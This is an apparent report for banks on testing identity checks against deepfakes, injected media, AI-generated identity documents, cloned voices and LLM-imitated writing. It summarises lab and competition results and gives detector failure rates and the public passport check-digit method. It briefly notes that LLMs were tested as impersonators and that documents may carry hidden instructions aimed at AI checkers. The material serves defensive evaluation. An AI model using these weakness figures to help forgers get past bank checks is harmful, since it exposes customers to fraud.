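Such a pass is evidence that the app's outer defences work, because a forger with similar skills and time would probably fail too. But if someone later publishes a tool that gets around those defences, the app will depend mainly on its forgery detector, whose performance the test didn't measure.

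Two evaluations by the test laboratory Ingenium show the difference. Biometric Update's *iProov becomes first vendor to achieve Ingenium Level 4* reports that the laboratory found no successful injection method in 40 days of testing iProov's product, which passed at CEN's high level. iProov (2026) also mentions tests with deepfakes shown to the camera, separate from the injection evaluation. In November 2025, Ingenium tested FaceTec's product with four injection methods, involving emulators, hooking and a modified phone. It delivered 15 types of forged media, and none succeeded. FaceTec's result therefore includes some evidence about what happens once forged media arrive, while iProov's is stronger evidence that they won't arrive.

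The laboratory BixeLab has reported similar successes. ID Tech Wire (2026) describes 600 injection attempts against a product from the company Aware, using ten species of fake and four methods. None of the attempts succeeded, and the product rejected no genuine users. Many of the attempts must have used the same species, so the results are much stronger evidence about repeated attacks with these ten species than about attacks with a new one.

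Burt (2026) reports in *Advance.AI targets regional growth as SE Asia's local IAD provider* that eight providers had passed independent injection tests by September 2026. In *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, Burt (2026) reports that Idemia's product also blocked every attack in October. These perfect scores don't show how hard the tests are, because the ISO/IEC draft lets the developer keep the report private and companies have little reason to announce a failure. Carta, who edited both documents and runs a test laboratory, warns that no system is invulnerable.

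The US laboratory accreditation programme, NVLAP, does not cover tests under CEN/TS 18099, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance*. BixeLab therefore described its evaluation of Advance.AI's product as closely aligned with the specification and said the result was not NVLAP-accredited.

The perfect scores for genuine users need similar caution. Biometric Update's *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics’ biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud* reports that Oz Forensics' product stopped every attack and rejected no genuine user on the web, Android or iOS. The virtual-camera detector by Kurmankhojayev and colleagues rejected 14.6% of genuine browser sessions and missed a tenth of attacks. Oz Forensics may have a much better product, with defences beyond virtual-camera detection, but a laboratory that runs a few hundred transactions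 on its own devices also tests far fewer unusual cameras and browsers than a service with 30,000 real sessions encounters.

A bank can learn more from the test by asking for two rounds. In the first, the laboratory attacks the finished app. In the second, the developer switches off the defences against injection methods, and the laboratory feeds every instrument directly to the forgery detector. The draft's scoring already allows for disabled defences, so the second round fits the existing procedure. The laboratory should report how many methods worked, how many instruments reached the detector and how many of those it accepted. The bank should then run the app's device checks on its own customers' phones and browsers, without acting on the results, and count how many honest customers the checks would have refused.

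## Testing identity document checks against forged and generated documents

Face checks can't stop a forger who puts their own photo on a false driving licence, because the selfie is live, comes from a real camera and matches the portrait. Only the document check and the comparison with official records can stop the application.

### What a document check examines

An image-based check works from photos or a short video of the card. The software identifies the type of document and compares the picture with what it knows about genuine cards of that type:

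| What the software examines | Sign of a forgery | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and fonts | Wrong spacing, letter shapes or field positions | A forger can copy the layout from a real card |
| Machine-readable zone or barcode | Data that differ from the printed text | A forger can change both |
| Fine background patterns | Broken or blurred lines | Phone photos lose detail |
| Hologram | A pattern that stays the same when the card tilts | Needs video |
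| Traces of a screen or printer | Interference patterns or printing dots | An injected image has none |
| Noise and compression | A field that differs from its surroundings | Printing and rephotographing the card can hide the difference |

*Verification of Dynamic Holographic Behavior in Identity Documents* (Pouliquen, 2026) is about the hologram check, which needs several video frames of the moving card.

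The machine-readable zone on a passport repeats the main details and adds check digits. To calculate one, the software multiplies the characters by 7, 3 and 1 in turn, adds the results and keeps the last digit. For the birth date 850412, the sum is 56 + 15 + 0 + 28 + 3 + 2 = 104, so the check digit is 4. If someone changes the year to 95, the sum becomes 111 and the digit should be 1. The check catches reading errors and careless edits, but the calculation is public, so a forger who knows the standard can work out the correct digit.

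Image generators can produce a whole card, swap the portrait or edit a single field. Whole cards are cheap: according to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, the operator of one underground site sold more than 10,000 AI-generated documents for about $15 each before his arrest. A portrait swap blends the new face into the card and removes the sharp edges that older detectors look for. An edited date or name may change only a tiny part of the picture. (A passport with a morphed portrait is a different problem, because the document itself is genuine.)

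Generators still make mistakes, especially outside the Latin alphabet. In 200 attempts to edit text on cards, the survey's researchers got correct characters in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali fields. A check that examines each character could use such errors to detect forgeries, although newer generators may not make them.

*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) concludes that open-source generators pose a limited threat to checks that inspect materials and texture, because the generators imitate only a document's general appearance. This is more reassuring for a border officer holding the card than for a bank checking a phone photo, which shows few of the physical features that separate a real card from a good picture of one.

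### The Rally's document results

The document track of the DHS Rally tested seven commercial systems. Microblink (2026), whose product did best, gives the pass mark for both the false acceptance rate (DFAR) and the false rejection rate (DFRR) as 10%, the same as NIST's limits for automated document inspection. Two systems met it for DFAR, three for DFRR, and only Microblink's for both. The figures below come from Microblink and from Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*:

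| System | Genuine documents rejected (DFRR) | Forgeries accepted (DFAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 3.15% | 0.88% |
| Incode | 0.6% | 13.79% |
| Unnamed system 3 | Above 10% | Just under 5.7% |
| Unnamed system 4 | Above 97% | Above 10% |

DHS also set a stricter goal for each rate. According to Biometric Update, only Microblink met the DFAR goal and only Incode met the DFRR goal. Incode's system accepted about one forgery in seven. A stricter threshold might lower that share, but the system would then also reject more genuine documents.

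A high rejection rate is not evidence that a system is secure. System 4 accepted fewer than 3% of genuine documents but more than 10% of forgeries, so a forged licence was over three times as likely to pass as a real one.

Even with Microblink's DFAR of 0.88%, the other checks are still needed. In the earlier example of a forger who enrols invented people in bulk, the fraud is profitable at any success rate above 0.5%. It would still be profitable at a DFAR of 0.88% if the forger's selfies also passed and nobody compared the details with official records.

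The forgeries came through the Homeland Security Investigations Forensic Laboratory, which its parent agency, ICE, describes as the only US crime laboratory specialising in travel and identity documents. Neither Microblink nor Biometric Update mentions AI-generated forgeries in the test. Incode refers to "synthetic and tampered documents" in an announcement but doesn't explain how they were made. It also claims to have detected fraudulent documents at the rates the programme's goals required, which conflicts with the published 13.79%, so the announcement is weak evidence about both the forgeries used and Incode's performance. DHS has since announced plans to add AI-generated documents, which suggests that the 2025 track had few or none.

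Accounts also differ on where the genuine documents came from. Microblink describes more than 2,000 from 23 states and Washington DC, while Biometric Update mentions only Maryland and California. Either way, the results cover only US cards, so a bank with foreign customers needs a separate test of their documents.

### Tests with generated and edited documents

Academic tests include generated documents, but often not identity cards. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran nine existing detectors on receipts, invoices, books and similar documents that 13 methods had generated or edited. They also trained their own detector on 46,000 photos of real documents and on copies that they had compressed and decoded with part of an older image generator, so every generator in the test was new to it. TwinD's developers used a similar training technique for faces.

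Half the images in each test were genuine, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The table compares PROBE, the existing detector with the best average, with the one trained on documents:

| Test images | PROBE | Trained on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Seedream 4.5, edited photos | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, edited photos | 81.8% | 97.3% |
| GPT-Image-2, whole documents | 51.2% | 83.9% |
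| Nano-Banana-2, whole documents | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| Nano-Banana-2, edited photos | 50.4% | 60.6% |
| Nano-Banana-2, edited electronic files | 36.1% | 50.0% |
| Average of all 17 tests | 70.2% | 85.3% |

Training the detectors on documents helped much more against some generators than against Nano-Banana-2, where it helped very little, so an average of 85% would mislead a bank whose attackers used that generator. The detectors did worst on the electronic files, probably because they had been trained on camera photos. A service that accepts uploaded PDFs or screenshots should test these separately or refuse them.

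Most of the useful traces were around text. Fu and colleagues raised their detector's average accuracy from 69.5% to 79.1% by having it examine the part of the page with the most text instead of the centre. But text also shifted the scores. One detector needed a threshold of 0.779 on areas without text and 0.214 on dense text to accept 95% of genuine images. A threshold that works for one country's card may therefore be wrong for another's.

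*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* tested nine publicly available models on printed identity cards. The study used generative editing to make 140 false cards, which were printed on plastic and each photographed with four devices. None of the models was good enough to use alone. At their default settings, they accepted 24% to 37% of the forgeries. With thresholds set to accept only 1% of forgeries, every model rejected at least 73% of the genuine documents.

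Those exact figures are uncertain, because 1% of the 560 attack photos is fewer than six and there were only 136 genuine photos. The models tested were not commercial document checks but research detectors and general-purpose AI models such as GPT-5, which has since had successors. A service that uses a general-purpose model also needs to consider instructions hidden in the document.

### Good scores on familiar cards

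The *DeepID* competition shows how much a detector's score can fall between practice cards and real ones. Teams trained on *FantasyID* (Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), a set of 362 invented cards with real faces. The organisers had printed the cards and captured images of them, then swapped faces or edited text in the images. Korshunov and colleagues set four existing detectors to accept 10% of forgeries in one part of the set. At that setting, the detectors rejected about half of the genuine cards in another part.

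*DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* (Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 26 teams on the invented cards and on a private set of 20,000 images of real documents. Teams were ranked by F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases and is 1 for a perfect detector. The winning team scored 0.991 on the invented cards and 0.719 on the real documents. The best score on the real documents was 0.788, from a team that scored 0.712 on the invented cards.

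The organisers also trained a text generator on the private documents and used it to change one small field at a time, such as a birth date or surname. No team's detector did better than chance on these edits. This test is harder than one with ready-made tools because it assumes the attacker has a collection of real documents, though a leak of customer documents could supply one.

One team added simple tests of edges and fonts, and a check that the dates on the card were plausible and in the right order. Together, these additions raised the overall score from 0.706 to 0.709. The date check can miss a birth date changed to make someone five years older, because the new date is usually still plausible.

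The winning team also noticed a flaw in the training data. The genuine images were saved at JPEG quality 95 and the forged ones at 75, so a detector could learn to recognise the compression instead of the forgery. The team varied the compression during training to prevent this. A laboratory should save its genuine and forged images in the same way, or it may measure how well a detector recognises compression instead of forgery.

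Checking each field separately seems to help. *Field-Localized Forgery Detection for Digital Identity Documents* (Kumar, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that crops out the portrait and text fields, scores each one and judges the card by its most suspicious field. On the *FantasyID* cards, its equal error rate was 18% for edited text and 25% for swapped faces, compared with about 50% for a detector that looked at the whole card. These rates are still too high for a bank, and the study did not test the detector on forgeries from a generator left out of its training data.

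Competitions on printed and displayed cards show some progress. In 2025, the best team in the track with shared synthetic training data had an equal error rate of 11.34%, and Incode won the other track with 6.36%, according to Biometric Update's *PAD for ID cards improving gradually*. The organisers rank teams by a weighted average of the genuine documents rejected at three settings:

rank score = 0.2 × BPCER at 10% APCER + 0.3 × BPCER at 5% APCER + 0.5 × BPCER at 1% APCER

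In the synthetic-data track, the best entry in 2025 rejected 40.48% of genuine documents on a weighted average. *The Third Competition on Document Forgery Detection on ID-Cards and Passports* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2026) reports 27.82% for the 2026 winner, although the test may also have changed.

### Designing the document test

Laboratories could adapt the design of another competition, Microblink's *The FREUID Challenge 2026*. Its forgeries include documents edited with widely available AI tools, which the organisers print and photograph again to remove the digital traces. They measure the share of forgeries a detector accepts when it rejects 1% of genuine documents, and they keep the final test set private. A bank's laboratory should add cards generated entirely by AI and submit each forgery both as a printed card and as an injected image, because different parts of the check have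 to catch the two forms.

At least one generator should be newer than the product under test. The laboratory should report the DFAR for each generator and type of change, and the DFRR for each type of document, all at the threshold the bank will use. Privacy law makes genuine documents hard to obtain. Programs such as *IDSPACE* (2026) can make synthetic documents for testing, but the DeepID results are a good reason to measure the DFRR on real cards.

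### Reading a signed chip

A bank that reads a passport's chip no longer has to judge a picture of the document. The chip stores the holder's details and portrait as separate files. The issuing state calculates a *hash* of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes, and signs the list of hashes. The bank accepts the files if

hash(fileᵢ) = hᵢ for every file i, and the signature on h₁, …, hₙ is valid

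It also checks that the signing key has a valid certificate from the issuing country. A forger can't swap the portrait or change a letter of the name without breaking the match, however good the image generator is. The bank should do these checks on its own server, since a forger can modify the app that reads the chip.

The signature proves that the state issued those data and that nobody has changed them, but not that the original passport is present, because someone could copy the files and signature together. Many chips therefore hold a secret key that never leaves the chip and use it to answer a fresh random challenge. Even then, *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* notes that an attacker can relay the messages to a genuine chip somewhere else.

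The signature also does not prove that the applicant is the passport's rightful holder. A thief can present a stolen passport, and its signature stays valid even after the owner reports the loss. The bank still needs a liveness check, a match between the selfie and the chip's portrait, and, where possible, a check for lost and stolen documents. The chip gives the face matcher a cleaner portrait than a photo of the printed page.

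A digital credential, such as a driving licence in a phone wallet, works in a similar way. The issuer signs the data, and the phone uses a stored key to sign a fresh challenge from the bank. This proves that the phone holding the credential responded, but a relative or thief who can unlock the phone may be using it. If the credential doesn't include a portrait, the bank has no face to compare with the selfie. The signatures will also be valid if the issuer gave the credential to an impostor.

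All of this depends on the signature algorithms remaining secure. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so the announcement is not evidence that passport or credential signatures are affected. A bank can record which algorithms its documents use so that it can respond quickly if one proves weak.

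Many customers can't use either method. Some have no passport, most US driving licences have no chip of this kind, and people who apply on a computer may have no way to read one. Digital credentials require a suitable phone and an issuer that offers them.

As with device attestation, the bank has to keep an alternative, in this case the photo check, and forgers can choose it. If 80% of customers use the chip, the photo check handles only 20% of applications but probably almost all of the forged documents. The bank should report the photo check's DFAR separately, since averaging it with the chip results would make the service look safer even though just as many forgeries got through.

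## Testing voice authentication against cloned speech

When a customer phones her bank, software called a matcher can compare her voice with an earlier recording. This is normally authentication, since she already has an account. A separate detector checks for synthetic speech. Cloned voices often fool the matcher, and the detector's error rate depends heavily on which program made the clone and how the phone line altered the sound.

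### How a voice check works

*Speaker verification* checks whether a recording comes from the person the caller claims to be. As in face matching, the bank compares an embedding of the new speech with one stored at enrolment, often called a voiceprint. The embedding captures qualities of the voice that stay fairly stable whatever the speaker says, and a good clone reproduces them.

A spoofing detector, also called a *countermeasure*, checks whether speech came from a person or a program, regardless of who is speaking. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) describes the usual design, in which one part extracts features from the sound and another classifies them. Many detectors take their features from a large neural network trained on genuine speech. The classifier then learns from genuine and synthetic recordings.

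Those examples are also the main weakness, because they make the detector too specific to the generators that produced them. The detector can even learn irrelevant cues. In the 2019 and 2021 collections from ASVspoof, a series of research competitions on detecting fake speech, the genuine recordings tended to have longer silences at the start and end. A detector could score well by measuring the silence, much as a document detector could exploit JPEG compression in the DeepID competition. Some researchers instead train the detector to model genuine speech closely and treat anything unusual as suspect, but King notes that even these systems have needed some fake speech for tuning.

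The forger can play the clone from a loudspeaker into a phone (a presentation attack) or feed it directly into the call (an injection attack). On an ordinary phone call the bank has no app on the caller's device, so it has only the audio to examine and can't check for a virtual microphone or a modified phone.

### What the telephone removes

A traditional phone line carries *narrowband* audio, sampled 8,000 times a second. Sampling can represent frequencies only up to half its rate, so the line loses everything above 4,000 hertz. People can still follow the conversation, but the detector can't use any traces that the generator left at higher frequencies. A *codec* then compresses the remaining sound by discarding detail that listeners hardly notice, including some that may help the detector recognize cloned speech.

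Compression can also make genuine speech look suspicious. Neural codecs rebuild the sound with a neural network, as voice-cloning systems do. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) warn in *ASVspoof 5* that this can leave traces in genuine speech similar to those in a fake.

*Clustering-Free End-to-End Spoof Diarization with Encoder-Decoder Attractors* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. Its detector had trained without any telephone or compressed audio, and the researchers tested it on the ASVspoof 2021 collection:

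| Transmission | Equal error rate (EER) |
|---|---|
| No codec | 3.97% |
| G.722, a wideband phone codec | 5.74% |
| A-law, standard landline coding | 14.64% |
| Public telephone network | 32.45% |
| GSM, an older mobile codec | 41.85% |

Guessing would give 50%. The telephone-network figure is an average of three training runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 14 percentage points. Lost bandwidth explains only part of the damage, since A-law and GSM are both narrowband but GSM caused nearly three times as many errors. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) reports that the collection has 25,938 clips for each kind of transmission, so uneven sample sizes don't explain the differences.

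A detector can do better than this on phone audio. Most leading entrants in the latest ASVspoof competition added compressed speech to their training data. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports a detector whose EER on that competition's data was between 2.88% and 3.49% for six of the seven codecs tested and 4.48% for the seventh, the most compressed. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024), one of the competition's entries, still performed worse on narrowband audio.

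### How many clones the matcher accepts

In January 2026, Hong, Jiang and colleagues tested a voice matcher against cloned speech from 50 Mandarin speakers, 25 men and 25 women (*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*). They trained three freely available cloning tools on 20 minutes of each person's speech, and each tool then produced 20 minutes of fake speech per person. They set the matcher's threshold to accept 0.01% of ordinary impostors, which is NIST's limit.

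| Cloning tool | Clones accepted | Average similarity to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| First text-to-speech tool | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| Second text-to-speech tool | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| Voice-conversion tool, which changes one speaker's voice into another's | 43.1% | 0.558 |

The matcher accepted clones thousands of times as often as it accepted strangers. Two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, so the second tool's average clone scores within the real customer's normal range. A threshold high enough to stop most of those clones would also reject many genuine callers.

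Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that clones can easily bypass commercial systems, but the matcher they describe is ECAPA-TDNN, a published research design that they trained on a public collection of about a million clips. A commercial product could do better or worse. The paper also reports acceptance rates without the share of genuine speakers rejected at the same threshold. A bank would need that figure to judge whether the threshold is practical.

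Twenty minutes of clean speech is easy to find for a podcaster or politician, but harder for most bank customers. Other cloning systems need only a few seconds, but Hong and colleagues did not test how often clones made from so little speech pass. Time and money are smaller obstacles. They estimate that training one of the free tools takes at most about two hours, and that commercial cloning services charge from under $1 to about $645 per voice. A threat model for voice should therefore state how much of the victim's speech the forger has, and the laboratory should test short and long samples separately.

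### Detectors and unfamiliar generators

Hong and colleagues also trained a detector on clones from the same three tools. It combined a network pre-trained on 436,000 hours of speech with a widely used classifier. Its EER was 0.83% on new speakers cloned with those tools, but rose to 24.84% on speech from eight newer generators that were not in its training data.

The second test contained only 326 clips, 157 genuine and 169 synthetic. At the equal-error threshold, the detector missed about 42 fakes and rejected about 39 genuine clips. If the fakes were independent samples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 19% to 32%. There were roughly 21 fakes per generator, too few to estimate the miss rate for any one generator with much precision. Some of the increase in errors could also come from the genuine clips, if their recording conditions differed from those in training. Even so, 0.83%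 is a poor guide to how the detector would perform against a new tool.

Background noise with a tenth of the power of the speech also raised the EER from 0.83% to 16.24%. Adding artificial distortions to the training data brought it down to 2.55%. Developers can prepare for noise and phone codecs this way because they know roughly what to expect, but they can't train on a generator that doesn't exist yet.

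### ASVspoof 5

The ASVspoof 5 competition provides much larger samples. Its recordings come from almost 2,000 volunteers reading audiobooks on their own equipment, whereas earlier editions used about 100 speakers in a studio. The main detection test has 138,688 genuine clips and 542,086 fakes. None of its 16 attacks appears in the training data, although a few are variants of attacks in the development data. The contributors tuned their clones against stand-in matchers and detectors, according to an earlier summary of the competition, *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024). The organisers also trimmed the silences from the test clips.

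Fifty-three teams took part. In the *closed* condition, where teams could train detectors only on the supplied data, the best EER was 8.61%. In the *open* condition, which allowed networks pre-trained on other speech, the best was 2.59%. A detector that had done well in earlier editions had an EER of 29.12%.

In the closed condition, the hardest attack to detect came from an older program that joins together pieces of recorded speech. Detectors with pre-trained networks detected that program's speech easily and performed worst against a system that clones a voice from a short sample. A laboratory that tests only the latest tools could miss an older one that still fools some detectors.

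After the competition, four of the top five teams in the open condition ran their detectors on 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake clips from each of several collections:

| Test data | EERs of the four detectors |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3–4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4–12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3–26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone track | 13.1–25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake track | 10.6–14.9% |
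| Public figures, from social media and video sites | 6.9–14.7% |

These collections differ in their genuine recordings as well as their fakes, so unfamiliar generators are probably not the only cause. The results also conflict with those of Hong and colleagues, whose detector had an EER of 3.48% on the 2021 telephone track although it was trained on Mandarin. The training data and the exact test clips differed, but a gap that wide makes it risky to predict a detector's performance on one collection from its rank on another.

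Seven of the 16 attacks added adversarial processing to a finished clone, aimed at the detector, the matcher or both. In the closed condition, processing aimed at the detector made one kind of clone substantially harder for most of the better entries to catch. Pre-trained networks greatly reduced the difference in detection between processed and ordinary clones. *ASASVIcomtech* still had an EER of about 5% on the four attacks with processing aimed at the matcher, higher than on the other attacks. Not every detector did worse on processed clones, and the best closed entry did better on some of them than on the originals.

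The competition also showed that a detector with a low EER can fail if its threshold is wrong. An EER uses a threshold chosen after the answers are known, but a bank has to set its threshold beforehand. The organisers therefore also scored each detector at a threshold fixed in advance, about −0.64. The winning detector, which had the 2.59% EER, gave every clip a score between 0 and 1, so at that threshold it accepted every fake. Teams did not have to put their scores on the expected scale, and Wang and colleagues show that a simple conversion largely fixes the problem.

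### Results since the competition

Newer results still vary by generator. The detector in *Unified Shared Encoder* had an overall EER of 3.60% on ASVspoof 5, but its EER on individual attacks ranged from 0.48% to 7.74%. The short-sample cloning system that had been hardest to detect in the open condition was also the hardest to detect here. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper from a detection company, cites studies in which detectors trained on the 2019 competition data had EERs of roughly 19% to 39% on newer collections.

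Updating a speech generator can weaken a detector. In *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*, Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained one speech generator further without using any detector. The new speech was of comparable quality, but existing detectors made more errors on it. Retraining a detector on this speech cut its equal error rate from 19.42% to 7.46%, measured on a different collection of voices. A detector's developer can therefore recover much of the loss, but only after obtaining samples from the updated generator.

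Forgers can also mix real and synthetic speech in one recording, for example by adding a cloned sentence to a genuine clip. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that detectors trained on ordinary fakes had difficulty with such mixtures. Training on the same kind of mixtures raised one type of detector's accuracy above 97%, but the study included only 12 speakers.

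*Teffic-Audio* (2026) concludes that evidence is still limited on how to build a detector that works across varied sources and generators. A detector's error rates on known generators don't establish a maximum error rate on new ones, which is one reason for the interest in probabilistic verification of voice detectors.

### One cost for the matcher and the detector

A bank needs to know how the two components perform together, with genuine callers, ordinary impostors and clones. ASVspoof 5 combines the errors for all three groups in one number, the *architecture-agnostic detection cost function* (a-DCF):

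a-DCF = α × (genuine callers rejected) + (1 − γ) × (ordinary impostors accepted) + γ × (clones accepted)

To set the weights, ASVspoof assumes that of 10,000 calls, 9,405 are genuine, 95 come from ordinary impostors and 500 use a clone. The penalty is 1 for rejecting a customer and 10 for accepting an impostor of either kind, so a system that accepted everybody would have a total penalty of (95 + 500) × 10 = 5,950. Dividing by that total gives α = 9,405/5,950 ≈ 1.58 and γ = 5,000/5,950 ≈ 0.84. Accepting everybody therefore scores 1, and a useful system should score well below that.

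Suppose a matcher rejects 2% of genuine callers and accepts 0.1% of ordinary impostors and 60% of clones. The bank adds a detector that rejects 5% of genuine callers. It misses 10% of clones from familiar generators and 40% from a new one. With invented figures and independent errors, the costs are:

| System | Genuine callers rejected | Ordinary impostors accepted | Clones accepted | a-DCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
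| Matcher alone | 2% | 0.1% | 60% | 0.54 |
| With detector, familiar generators | 6.9% | 0.1% | 6% | 0.16 |
| With detector, new generator | 6.9% | 0.1% | 24% | 0.31 |

For the middle row, the calculation is 1.58 × 0.069 + 0.16 × 0.001 + 0.84 × 0.06 ≈ 0.16. The detector lowers the cost even against the new generator, but it helps much less.

These scores depend on how common clones are. If only 10 of 10,000 calls used a clone and 9,895 were genuine, the matcher alone would cost about 259 units and the system with the detector about 690, even against familiar generators. The bank would be better off without the detector, which would reject hundreds more customers to stop five or six clones. But if each accepted impostor cost 1,000 times as much as a rejected customer, the totals would be about 6,300 without the detector and 1,400 with it. A bank should therefore recalculate the cost with its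 own fraud rates and losses before using a competition ranking to choose a product.

In the competition, the organisers' matcher alone had an a-DCF of 0.687. Combining it with a detector that performed poorly on the new data lowered this only to 0.681. The best complete system scored 0.281 in the closed condition and 0.076 in the open one. All these figures use the best threshold for the test data, so they are optimistic.

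### Designing the voice test

A laboratory should send genuine and cloned speech through the same phone lines and codecs, with the same background noise, and process silences the same way, so that cloning is the only difference between the recordings. The ASVspoof 5 track that tests a matcher and detector together assumes that the attacker injects the clone into the call without playing it through the air, so the laboratory needs a separate test for clones played through loudspeakers.

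The clones should come from several generators, including at least one newer than the detector and one old enough that developers may have stopped training on it. For each generator, the laboratory should report the share of clones that passed the matcher, the detector and both. It should also report the share of genuine callers rejected on each type of line. As in the face-matching test, it should fix both thresholds in advance and repeat the whole test after a detector update.

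### Whether to keep voice authentication

For services that follow its authentication rules, NIST states that "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." These services can still use face recognition at login if they have attack detection. NIST does not explain the voice ban specifically, but its general reasons for limiting biometrics apply strongly to voice, since recordings of people are often public and clones are easy to make. NIST also recommends comparing biometrics on the user's own device because central systems are open to larger attacks, but a bank that checks callers by phone normally has to compare their voices centrally.

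The study by Hong and colleagues gives the ban some support. NIST recommends that biometric systems for login let through less than 7% of impostor attacks. If the errors of the matcher and detector in that study were independent, together they would accept 11% to 21% of clones from unfamiliar generators, and the detector would reject a quarter of genuine callers. They would accept less than 1% of clones from the three familiar tools. The same voice system could therefore meet or miss NIST's recommendation depending on which generators the laboratory used.

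McConvey (2026), in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations*, reports that the vendors Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop are adding continuous fraud detection to calls. Continuous checking gives the detector more speech to analyse and forces the forger to keep up the imitation, but it also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine speech segments and the errors are independent, ten checks in one call would flag almost 10% of honest customers at least once.

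The market is still growing. *Deepfake defense draws new capital as voice detection checks near 5.5B* (Singal, 2026) reports a $25 million investment in the voice company Modulate and a forecast of almost 5.5 billion voice detection checks a year by 2028. According to *Deepfakes are overwhelming businesses unprepared to deal with AI threat* (McConvey, 2026), Pindrop, which sells deepfake defences, says that attacks are outpacing companies' defences and that 93% of business leaders fear they are unprepared. Neither the investment nor the fear shows that the products work.

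Voice is easier to defend as one signal among several. It works on any phone and asks little of a customer who is already talking, and a forger who clones it still has to get past the other checks. Hong and colleagues recommend combining voice with other factors instead of relying on it alone. Two of the six researchers work at WeBank, a Chinese online bank. NIST is stricter and excludes voice even when the customer also has a physical authenticator.

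How much a voice match proves depends on the type of impostor. In the example above, a genuine caller is about 1,000 times as likely as an ordinary impostor to pass, but only about four times as likely as someone using a clone from a new generator. A match is therefore good evidence that the caller isn't a stranger with stolen account details, but weak evidence that the caller isn't using such a clone.

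A bank outside NIST's rules can reasonably run further checks when a caller's voice doesn't match or is suspected of being a clone. It shouldn't let a match unlock the account, approve a large payment or replace a confirmation in the customer's app. Help desk staff shouldn't take reassurance from a match either, because a forger can use the same clone to persuade them.

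## Testing checks based on writing, typing, questions and conversation

A forger can type or paste machine-written text into any form or chat window, so a check on text has no camera or microphone to protect. Some services compare a customer's writing or typing with earlier samples. Others ask questions that only the customer should be able to answer, or rely on an employee's judgement during a call or chat. LLMs have been surprisingly poor at imitating an ordinary person's writing style, but style-checking software wrongly rejects too many honest users to replace a face match or a login code.

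### How software compares two texts

*Authorship verification* decides whether the same person wrote two texts. A bank could use it to compare a customer's new message with messages she sent last year. The bank needs those earlier messages, so it can't use this method to check a new customer opening an account.

Many current systems compare embeddings, as face matchers do. They accept the new text if its distance from the earlier one, which is one minus the cosine similarity, is below a threshold. Other methods count short sequences of characters, or compare the grammar with models of the customer's writing and of other people's. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, put six such methods on one scale by converting each score into a log-likelihood ratio:

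LLR = log [ p(score | same author) / p(score | different authors) ]

A positive value favours the same author, a negative value favours a different one, and a value near zero is inconclusive.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, measured how well six embedding networks distinguish real people by their writing, using Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 reviewers. The best network, a version of LUAR, had an AUC of 0.961. Its average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between reviews by different people.

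That is far below the accuracy of a face matcher. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for deepfake detectors, the network would wrongly reject about 11% of genuine texts and accept about 11% of texts by strangers at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. To meet NIST's face-matching limit of one false match in 10,000, it would have to reject roughly 90% of genuine texts. The 90% figure is only a rough guide because it depends on the extreme end of the curve. Messages to a bank are also usually much shorter than 700 words, which gives the software less to compare.

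### How well LLMs imitate ordinary writers

A forger can carry out a simple attack with an LLM and a few samples of the victim's writing. Gupta and Ishihara gave six LLMs three reviews by each of 100 people and asked for a review of a different kind of product. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the samples was below 0.265, the threshold that best distinguished real authors from one another.

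| Model | Accepted, simple instructions | Accepted, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% |

Gemini did well largely by copying. Under each set of instructions, its reviews repeated about 700 sentences word for word from the samples, while the real authors' reviews had only 58 such matches with each other. The detailed instructions had told it not to copy. A copied text that passes is still a successful attack, but a bank could catch it by searching the customer's old messages for the same sentences. This works only if the bank has the texts the forger copied.

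The other five models produced reviews that were, on average, at least as far from the victim's as a stranger's reviews would be. Sawant (2026), in *PersonalBench*, found a wider gap with 50 bloggers and the open model Qwen 3. Here a higher number means a closer match:

| Texts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two sets of posts by the same blogger | 0.756 |
| Posts by two different bloggers | 0.626 |
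| A blogger's posts and imitations based on five samples | 0.508 |
| A blogger's posts and LLM posts written without any samples | 0.484 |

The samples helped only slightly. Qwen's posts were much more similar to each other (0.858) than to any blogger's, even when it was imitating different people. Qwen has its own style, which in these comparisons outweighed anything it copied from the victim.

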